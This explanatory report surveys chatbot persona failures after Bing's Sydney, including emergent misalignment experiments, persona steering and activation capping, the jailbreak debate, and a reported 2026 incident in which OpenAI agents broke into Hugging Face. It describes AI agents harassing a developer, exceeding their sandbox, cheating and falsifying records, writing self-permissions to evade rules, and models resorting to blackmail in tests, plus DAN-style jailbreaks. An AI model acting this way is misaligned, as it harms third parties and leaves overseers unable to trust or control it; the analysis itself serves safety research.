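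The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate accounts and carry out tasks by itself. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh analysed its records with a reader's help and found activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in. The agent apologised some hours later for getting too personal, according to The News' *Can AI bully humans?*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report.

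About six days after the attack, the agent's owner came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. He said he had mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want", and had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand.

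He also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when right. It also included the rule "Don't be an asshole", which the agent evidently followed less closely. The AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes Shambaugh's comment that it was remarkable how ordinary the file was. The file described a character in plain language and used none of the usual jailbreak tricks.

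Nobody can verify the owner's story. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the owner had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. He argued that the posts came too fast for a human author, differed in style from the owner's writing and used a different kind of apostrophe. This is good evidence that software wrote the text, but weaker evidence about who wanted it written, because the owner could have sent an instruction at any point in those 59 hours.

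For a comparison with Sydney, it matters whether the owner ordered the attack. If he did, the agent was a tool for harassment, but if he didn't, a mildly combative description was enough to produce conduct that he says he never foresaw. Shambaugh thought the distinction mattered little to the public, because either way personal attacks now take little effort. A reader objected that it matters a lot who did it.

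The agent may have written part of that description itself. OpenClaw's standard file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", and the owner said he didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh suspected a mixture of the owner's text and the agent's own edits. It's also unclear which model was responsible, because the owner had rotated among several from different companies. As a result, no single company had a full view of what the agent was doing, and none has explained or fixed the behavior. Activity on the agent's account stopped shortly after the owner came forward.

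A third-hand report from September 2026 describes something similar inside OpenAI. According to 72news.ru's *Невыпущенная нейросеть OpenAI прописала инструкции для обхода ограничений*, which summarises the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model had written instructions for getting around its rules into task descriptions. In one, the model described itself as independent of the assistant's role and subordinate to no company or government, and gave itself permission to refuse users and never apologise. OpenAI caught this before any release, and the summary gives no indication that a user had asked for it.

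### How the causes compare with Sydney's

| Case | Provoked by a user? | How long it lasted | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, February 2023 | Sometimes | About ten days after launch | Missing or poor safety training (disputed), made worse by long chats | Short chats, then further training |
| Gemini, November 2024 | No sign of it | One message | Unexplained single output | Not described |
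| GPT-4o, April 2025 | No | About four days | Training that rewarded approval | Return to the previous version |
| Grok, May 2025 | No | Some hours | Changed instructions | Change undone, prompts published |
| Grok, July 2025 | Partly | 16 hours | Changed instructions, with content from the model or from X | Old instructions removed |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | No | Several months | Training that rewarded a playful style | Reward removed, data filtered |
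| Yuanbao, January 2026 | No sign of it | A few replies | Unexplained output | Internal review |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Only by rejecting its code | One post, left online | Personality file (unverified) | None by a developer |

Nobody has traced a later case to missing safety training. That fits Branwen's explanation of Sydney, since every large company did such training by 2024 and none released a chatbot that threatened people day after day. But this doesn't show that the training solved the problem, because GPT-4o's fault came from the training itself, and a few sentences of instructions were enough to get past Grok's.

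Sydney may also have more in common with the later cases than Branwen's explanation implies. If Mikhail Parakhin is right that his team made Sydney edgy on purpose, Microsoft chose a manner that it expected users to like and got much more of it than it wanted. Roughly the same thing happened to OpenAI with GPT-4o's approval of users and to xAI with Grok's offensiveness. On that account, Microsoft and OpenAI were both trying to please their users, even though Sydney turned out hostile and GPT-4o fawning.

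Long quarrels, which Microsoft blamed for much of Sydney's behaviour, can still affect a chatbot, although the student in Michigan was not quarrelling with Gemini. 24tv.ua's *Исследование* relays a *Guardian* report on researchers who gave ChatGPT excerpts from real disputes. The replies grew more hostile as the rudeness continued, and some contained insults and threats, including one to damage a car. Vittorio Tantucci of Lancaster University, who worked on the study, said the model sometimes became more aggressive than the people had been. Two outside linguists urged caution. Dan McIntyre noted that ChatGPT had produced such replies only when given a very specific context, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

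### How often such failures happen

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often chatbots misbehave. They become known because someone shared a shocking screenshot, and people rarely share conversations in which a chatbot behaved normally. Chatbots also have far more conversations now than in 2023, so reports could become more common even if each conversation became safer.

Suppose ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 each had one conversation a week, and one conversation in ten million ended like the student's with Gemini. That would be 50 such conversations a week. If OpenAI halved the rate, there would still be 25, and newspaper readers would notice no difference.

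A company could measure this much better than outsiders can by running a detector over all its conversations. A detector that raised a false alarm once in 100,000 conversations would flag about 5,000 harmless ones a week along with the 50 real cases, and a small team could read that many. None of the companies published such a measurement when it explained its failure. Google's claim that Gemini's message was isolated may be true, but a number would make it far more convincing.

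Open hostility was probably more frequent in Sydney than in its successors, though the comparison is rough. Bing's chatbot was open only to people admitted from a waiting list, yet within about a week Evan Hubinger had collected eleven examples of its misbehaviour. Gemini had many more users and produced one famous hostile message, in November 2024. The same comparison doesn't work for flattery, because people rarely complain about a chatbot that agrees with them.

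Researchers have tried to count the milder and more common failures. MIRI cites *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed millions of conversations and estimated that about 76,000 a day have a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. MIRI doesn't give the total number of conversations, so readers can't tell from its account whether this is a high rate. The estimate also includes conversations with this potential whether or not the user actually lost touch with reality.

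Standard tests can at least compare products. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six leading models in more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025. It scored them from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material. Babel's *Дослідження* reports that Claude came first with 80 and Grok last with 21. So Grok was still weak in this area after the July repairs, and other companies had done much better. But the League chose the questions, and its scores don't measure how often Grok brings up such views unprompted.

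### Quick repairs and poor foresight

These cases can be described as ordinary software errors. Each company found a particular change that it could undo. xAI switched off its faulty code after 16 hours, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Software companies often release bad updates, and most people would not say that those companies have lost control of their programs.

MIRI is more pessimistic, arguing that nobody understands these models well enough to find the cause of such a problem, so developers can only patch the symptoms by trial and error. Musk's hours of fiddling with the system prompt fit that description. The GPT-4o case also fits to some extent. OpenAI's tests looked good and each change had passed separately, but the company learned from the public what the changes did in combination.

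Still, GPT-4o is weaker evidence for MIRI's view than it first appears. OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the danger, and a few testers felt that something was off. OpenAI could have written a test for the problem if it had been looking for it, and it has since added one. xAI's July failure was even more foreseeable, because xAI had told its chatbot not to worry about giving offence and let it take its cue from posts on X.

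The goblin case is the best evidence that developers can't foresee what a small change will do. OpenAI made a minor adjustment for an optional feature, a playful writing style, without knowing that its reward favoured mentions of goblins. The adjustment altered the company's models in a way that nobody had reason to test for. The effect was harmless only by chance, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the reward favours, whether or not the developer knows what that is.

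Quick repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. GPT-4o's flattery was so heavy and widespread that OpenAI knew about it within three days. The fondness for goblins was subtler, and finding its cause took about four months from the first measurements. By then the next model was already in training. A slight tendency to encourage people's worst ideas might be just as hard to spot, and users would be less likely to report it.

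Fixing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Google could make similar messages less likely, but the student had already read the one sent to him. MJ Rathbun's attack stayed online even after the agent apologised, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Many of those commenters had come straight to the agent's blog without seeing his account or the discussion of the code.

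## What experiments show about why personas fail

OpenAI's goblins spread from a reward meant for one optional writing style. Researchers have produced the same kind of spread on purpose, with worse results. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The retrained model then answered some questions unrelated to programming by writing about killing people and taking over the world, although nothing like that appeared in the training examples. Betley's team used the term *emergent misalignment* for this effect, where training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave more generally.

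### From bad code to general malice

Betley's team got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team chose those eight after seeing the results, because they were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Two control conditions narrow down the cause. A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code did not become hostile, so extra training on code isn't enough by itself. Another copy was trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It didn't become hostile either, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. The copies that did become hostile had been trained to give users insecure code without telling them it was insecure.

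In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad answers. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, then trained copies of the model on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

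The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, but every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment. When the team asked a copy trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, perhaps partly because the models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd joke answers, which the graders counted separately. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes similar work at Imperial College London, where training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports had a stronger effect than training on insecure code.

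OpenAI also trained on bad examples a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. That version ended up about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the ordinary model's earlier safety training gave it little protection.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The researchers gave the reasoning model o3-mini a higher score when its own answers were wrong, without showing it any bad answers to copy. A score contains far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues concluded that general malice must be easy to learn, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it. Safety training did help here, since the version without it became substantially more misaligned.

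O3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers. After this training, it sometimes described itself in that reasoning as another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or DAN, from the 2022 jailbreak.

### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each with different random starting conditions. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers measured how much worse a copy trained on insecure code scored than a copy trained on secure code. For an opening about being betrayed by someone trusted, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun".

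Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned on both runs. Three others became misaligned on one run. The first two were among the largest models in the study, and across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, size had a correlation of 0.67 with the strength of the effect.

That gives some support to Evan Hubinger's 2023 guess that failures like Sydney's might be a bigger problem in larger models. But the correlation depends heavily on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Models that initially behaved better also worsened more, regardless of size. Some kinds of bad data can also misalign small models. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

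Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found, more hopefully, that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became hostile. DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill after 8 of about 40 steps, with no detectable misalignment on that run. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI doesn't let customers save copies of GPT-4o partway through, so for that model the researchers made each training step much smaller. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment but only 2.3% of the skill.

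Their conclusion that emergent misalignment is preventable is too strong. A copy counted as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the secure one, and that test could miss a small difference. When they used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average less than halfway through training. Stopping early never avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. The comparison is a little unfair because a model trained to endanger patients will do badly on questions about human safety, but a company with flawed medical data would have the same problem.

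### The toxic persona

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, simpler network. It learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. Each component, called a *feature*, is a direction in the space of activations, and people can often name what it represents.

The team compared how active each feature was before and after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. It tested these by *steering*, which means adding a multiple $c$ of a feature's direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model writes:

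$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v$$

A positive $c$ strengthens the feature and a negative $c$ weakens it. The team found ten features that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when strengthened and made the retrained copies behave better when weakened.

It called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It is also active on jailbreaks that have a model play a character, so DAN and the bad car advice may work partly through the same feature. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

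This suggests an explanation. During its main training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. A villain would give bad advice, so becoming more like a villain is a quick way for the model to fit the new examples, and it picks up the villain's other habits too. In terms of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a jailbreak makes the nasty author more likely for one conversation, while training on bad advice makes him more likely in every conversation.

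Different training sets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and steering with a single feature didn't reproduce any of them exactly, so the results are more complicated than a switch between two personas.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made hostile, and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples (the paper's summary table gives 200), misalignment fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well and reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

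But the recovery was incomplete. On a broader set of questions, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level even after 180 steps. The copy retrained on health advice was also still more likely than the one retrained on secure code to write insecure code, the fault that had led to the wider misbehaviour.

The feature could also give early warning. In mixtures of good and bad training data, misalignment appeared in tests once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the tests still detected no misalignment. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test for misalignment, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

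Wang and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had an easy case. The researchers knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it at will, and were comparing a model before and after brief training. When they ranked features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to read. They did not show that someone who didn't already know about the danger would have recognised it in that list. OpenAI's staff had also measured the rise in goblins early on without being alarmed, so an early warning may not be enough.

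### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Chen and colleagues introduced Anthropic's *persona vectors* in 2025. They first choose a character trait, then find the direction in the model's activations that goes with it. They can then measure the trait by how far the activations point in that direction, and change it by steering. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues also found that training can push a model along these directions in ways its developers didn't expect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of steering among the best available defences against emergent misalignment.

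Lu and colleagues applied the method to whole characters instead of single traits. They told three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role over 1,200 answers. The roles differed most along a range from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' normal assistant persona was near the professional end of that range.

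The *assistant axis* is the direction from the average role to the normal assistant:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

A high value on this axis means the model is behaving much like its usual self. When the team steered models slightly toward lower values, the models more readily dropped the assistant persona. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, called itself Alex Carter and claimed over ten years' experience. With stronger steering, the models often became mystical and theatrical.

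The axis also exists in base models, before any safety training. Steering a base model towards the assistant end made it describe itself more often as a therapist or consultant. So developers seem to build the assistant largely from helpful human characters already present in the base model. Lu and colleagues think later training ties the model only loosely to the assistant persona.

"The Assistant Axis" tested how well three language models keep to the assistant persona. Other models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the persona when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature, even though the user wasn't trying to jailbreak them. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress,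 Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

This fits Kevin Roose's session with Sydney fairly well, since he questioned it about its rules and its "shadow self". The results fit less well with Gwern Branwen's idea that each odd reply makes the next one odder, because the user's latest message mattered more than the model's previous position on the axis. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A limit on chat length, like Microsoft's, might therefore work mainly because people take a while to ask questions like Roose's. But users' messages depend on what the chatbot has just told them, so it is hard to separate the effect of the messages from that of the earlier replies. These models were also trained much more carefully than Sydney may have been.

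Drift doesn't always lead to harm. The team gave one model thousands of role prompts and followed each with dangerous questions. The further the model's first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often it answered them, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful. A detector based on the axis alone would raise many false alarms about harmless storytelling.

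To limit drift, the team invented *activation capping*. It leaves the activations alone while their value on the axis is above a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise raises them to the threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\left(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the value on the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1. With a threshold of 10, the formula adds 6 units in the assistant's direction if the value drifts down to 4, and adds nothing if the value is 12. The researchers set the threshold near the assistant's typical value and applied the formula at several neighbouring layers.

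On Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores for general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions or emotional intelligence. Many of these jailbreaks would still succeed, because without capping they worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three models. A 60% cut would lower a 70% success rate to just under 30%. Capping also targets only one family of attacks.

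A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* called the work real progress and suggested that a model with such controls built in might escape the theorem of Wolf and colleagues. That is less clear for a capped model than for a separate filter, because a capped model is still a language model that always gives some answer. The theorem's description of a model as a mixture of two components might fit it just as well.

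### Whether Sydney came back

If a model's persona is one of many characters it learned from text, Branwen's forecast that Sydney would return through the training data is plausible. But it is hard to tell a returning Sydney from any other rude chatbot.

Some of the Sydney-like personas that Branwen listed in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (in Claude 3 Opus, Copilot and the base version of Llama 3.1) brought up being language models without being asked, or made manipulative threats. He thought the Claude 3 Opus and Copilot personas might have come from the Bing chats because the timing fitted. The *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* of links on his website also includes a Gemini conversation about the problems of ageing adults, labelled "Sydney Ending". It appears to be the one in which Gemini told a student to die.

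Each of these has other possible explanations. Copilot is the successor to Bing's chatbot, so Microsoft may have passed on data or instructions directly. Gemini's message was cruel, but it had none of Sydney's habits, such as repetitive sentences or claims to be a good Bing. OpenAI's toxic persona feature responds to many kinds of villains, and a model trained on text about villains could produce a threat without transcripts of Sydney. People looking for Sydney are also likely to notice and report conversations that resemble Sydney's.

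*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* offers more systematic evidence. Two researchers at Charles University in Prague had 12 models write 4,536 children's stories about animals, most with a hidden meaning about AI or people. They gave the models no system prompt, the original Bing prompt, or only the sentence "You are Sydney". The short prompt was enough for newer models to imitate Sydney. Claude 4.5 Sonnet even produced her repetitive phrasing, which the researchers thought had originally come from a technical fault that modern models don't have.

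The Sydney character got into later models, as Branwen predicted, but in this collection she appeared only when someone asked for her. Given the original Bing prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote that it was Claude, not Sydney, before telling its story. The collection contains nothing from Llama 4, the model for which Branwen had made his most specific forecast. It also covers only fables, in which a chatbot has little reason to threaten anyone.

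Tice and colleagues tested the broader claim that text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different data. One got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The team then described situations to each model and had it choose between a good action and a bad one that would help an AI gain power or avoid being shut down. There were two sets of these questions, and the invented documents dealt with situations like those in the first set only. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

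| Training text | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models choose better, which supports Branwen's general point. But adding bad examples had surprisingly little effect, raising the rate of bad choices by six points on matching questions and not at all on the others. With two options, random guessing would pick the bad one half the time, and a model trained on over seven million stories of misbehaving AI picked it hardly more often than that. Sydney's transcripts from February 2023 are a tiny amount of text by comparison.

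After all four models received the same further training, the one trained with the bad examples chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away afterwards. The good examples had a more lasting effect. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Bad examples did produce a lasting increase in bad choices when they were added only near the end of the main training.

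These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and each cost so much to train that the team couldn't repeat the runs. Their further training was also much simpler than what large companies use. The results make it less likely that Sydney's transcripts alone could turn a modern chatbot hostile. They don't rule out that the transcripts made Sydney easier to imitate, an effect the fables show more directly.

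### What this means for the two readings

The strongest support for the alarmed reading is how little it took to change GPT-4o. After training on slightly wrong car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank, when a developer would have expected only bad answers about cars. OpenAI also found a case that nobody had planned. A version of GPT-4o for internal testing, trained to answer every request, had begun recommending suicide to users without being asked, and further training on ordinary human writing made this worse. Wang and colleagues think the training had probably generalised in an unintended way.

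The optimists can point out that OpenAI found a direction inside the model that largely controlled the problem, and that it reversed most of the damage with at most a few hundred harmless examples. Steering and capping resemble the direct interference with an AI's thoughts that Quintin Pope described in 2023, and they worked despite the gap in understanding that worried Nate Soares.

Anyone with the same access can change a model just as easily. Sara Hooker, who leads the research institute Cohere Labs, told Quanta Magazine that "you can very effectively steer a model toward whatever objective you want". Someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the capping or steer the model towards the toxic persona. OpenAI's customers can't reach GPT-4o's activations, but they have been able to train their own copies of it, which is how outsiders produced emergent misalignment in a commercial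 model. Their training changed only those copies, not the ChatGPT that everyone else was using.

None of the methods for detecting or limiting these shifts has been shown to work on a chatbot in public use. OpenAI tested its features on research copies of GPT-4o, and Lu and colleagues tested capping on downloadable models talking to simulated users. Neither team reported using its method in a product. Google and Tencent have the access to check whether Gemini and Yuanbao had drifted from the assistant persona when they insulted users, but neither has published such a check.

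## Whether these failures show misuse or misalignment

The optimists of 2023 saw a jailbreak as something a user does to a model, so they called any resulting harm misuse. Alarmed observers saw a fault in the model, reasoning that a chatbot that had properly learned its rules wouldn't drop them when a request was reworded. The persona experiments don't settle the question, because their finding that a model's character can change easily fits both views. The answer matters because a company can fight misuse by keeping bad users out, but in 2026 OpenAI had to explain serious rule-breaking by agents when no bad user was involved.

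### The argument from jailbreaks

A model can behave badly because its developer rewarded bad behaviour. *Inner misalignment* is a different failure, in which the developer rewards the right behaviour but the model learns another aim that gives the same results only while conditions resemble those in training. Similarly, a pupil who notices that every exercise in a chapter needs multiplication can get full marks by always multiplying, but will make mistakes when the next chapter needs other operations.

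*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that jailbroken chatbots are like that pupil. It considers only flagrant requests, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or help with hacking a hospital. No human rater ever approved of such an answer, so the training rewarded the right behavior. The model has learned from its training text that people condemn these acts, and it apparently retains that information while jailbroken. Companies also have strong financial and legal reasons to prevent jailbreaks.

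The rule against helping people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm is simple and very common in training text. Optimists such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope expect capable models to pick up widespread human values fairly readily. If they are right, this should be one of the easiest rules to teach. Yet a model that refuses a plain request may grant the same request in an unfamiliar form that wouldn't fool a person. The author concludes that models have learned narrow cues for refusing rather than the rule.

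How much this should trouble an optimist depends on how often a basically well-meaning model would fall to jailbreaks anyway. If $J$ is the fact that jailbreaks have persisted for years, then

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid J)}{P(\text{hard}\mid J)}=\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(J\mid\text{easy})}{P(J\mid\text{hard})}$$

where "easy" and "hard" mean that good values are easy or hard to train. Take someone who thinks the two equally likely, and who would expect persistent jailbreaks with 95% probability if alignment is hard. If she gives them only a 10% chance when alignment is easy, her confidence that it is easy should fall from 50% to about 10%. If she gives them 60%, it should fall only to 39%. The author clearly has something like the first figure in mind, and most of the replies amount to reasons for the second.

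The author adds that if companies did finally stop jailbreaks, this would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because success after years of trial and error doesn't show that the problem was easy. That is reasonable, but it means the test could give the optimists' view little support.

### Other explanations of a jailbreak

One reader compared a jailbroken model to the hero of *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a child destroys an alien planet because adults told him it was only a simulation. Deceiving Ender doesn't give him bad values. Another reader objected that jailbreaks don't generally work by making the model believe something false. We would call a person unethical if he let himself be talked into a murder he knew was wrong.

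Another commenter replied that many jailbreaks do rest on a lie. They tell the model a story in which helping would be right, and the model is gullible enough to believe it. This could work only on a model that had already absorbed some morality. But the explanation covers only some jailbreaks, since others are near-gibberish and contain no story. The same commenter noted that rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak makes it much less effective, which shouldn't happen if the story alone made it work. Nobody in the thread knew how common each kind is, although existing collections of real jailbreaks could be used to find out.

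The character that complies may also not be the one the developer trained. A language model can produce many characters, and a prompt like DAN swaps the assistant for another. On this view, alignment is a property of individual characters rather than of the whole model. OpenAI's experiments lend this some support, since the "toxic persona" feature is active on jailbreaks of this type. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the whole model is safe. That requires a developer to train a good character and keep the model in that character when a user tries to change it. The author takes jailbreaks as strong evidence that developers can't yet keep the model in character, and as weaker evidence that the assistant itself has faulty values.

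The last reply is that attackers search for rare failures. This was a weak reply in December 2022, when anyone could paste in the DAN prompt. It looks stronger now that FAR.AI has run 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. But much of that improvement comes from filters around the model, which are not evidence of what the model has learned. In Anthropic's tests of early 2025, safety training alone stopped few jailbreaks.

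The post makes a good case that safety training taught models something narrower than the intended rule. Its case for calling this inner misalignment is weaker, because that term implies an aim. An inconsistent habit of refusing isn't an aim, and a jailbroken chatbot that helps one user with nerve agents doesn't then seek out others to help. Better evidence would be a model that kept working towards something its developer had forbidden without anyone prompting it to.

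### MIRI's memo

In its memo on developers' limited control, MIRI lists jailbreaks and failures of that kind together. It argues that a model's friendly manner is no sign of underlying friendliness, since a jailbreak of a few words can make any AI to date behave radically differently from how its developer intended. It uses Grok's "MechaHitler" posts to argue that developers grow their models instead of designing them.

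The phrase "a few words" is out of date for the best-protected products, at least for whole fields of weapons knowledge. MIRI also describes the assistant as a persona that AIs are trained to fake, which assumes a truer self behind it. The persona experiments found a range of characters, including the assistant, and no evidence that any of them was the real one.

Other examples in the memo are more relevant. In 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start because of a bug. The model got into the software running the exercise and obtained the answer there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet frequently cheated on hard programming problems, and one user reported that it apologised when caught, then continued cheating in places that were harder to spot. In experiments published by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail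 or leaks when they had no other way to reach their goals or avoid replacement. The researchers had designed that situation deliberately, whereas nobody had planned o1's workaround, which turned out to be the example that best anticipated what happened in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a given program using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had also reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

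According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving one another messages on 12 May. One team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages later that month, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about them, and testing resumed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. By the time OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, agents had also taken control of some of the company's research computers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

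Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, then spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had argued with the optimists in 2023. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale.

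The apparent motive was to pass the test. Many agents had tasks that couldn't be done as instructed. According to Greenblatt (2026), they worked out within four hours how to cheat on any task. But they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers too, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited some interest in the scorer, and it was the main reason for around 60. About 30 joined mainly to steal solutions.

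They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check the method, so the agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

Agents often recognized in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. One declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But these objections rarely changed what agents did. One noted that the attack was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

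The agents knew that they were attacking a real company, so unlike Ender, they didn't mistake a real attack for a game. Nobody had to search for this failure, since over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. These agents weren't a representative sample of all the agents in the test, because most had come across the board while looking for a way to cheat, but no person had pushed any of them.

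The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsified tests. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not people, so the incident looks more like exam cheating on a huge scale than like the hidden plot against humans that some pessimists fear. But the evidence for this is limited. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and said they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

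### Training that rewards success

The investigators' remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI looked into it. It found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, briefly considered whether this was allowed, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

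In this case, the reward favoured the wrong behaviour at least some of the time, so the agents may simply have learned what OpenAI taught them. The jailbreak argument depends on a different failure, in which training rewards the right behaviour but the model fails to generalise from it.

OpenAI also blamed the impossible tasks. Before the incident, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

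A simplified calculation shows why such tasks are dangerous. Suppose that an agent earns 1 for passing and $r$ for honestly reporting that it can't do the task. A cheat passes with probability $p$, and with probability $d$ someone catches it and imposes a penalty $c$. On an impossible task, training favours cheating whenever

$$p - d\,c > r$$

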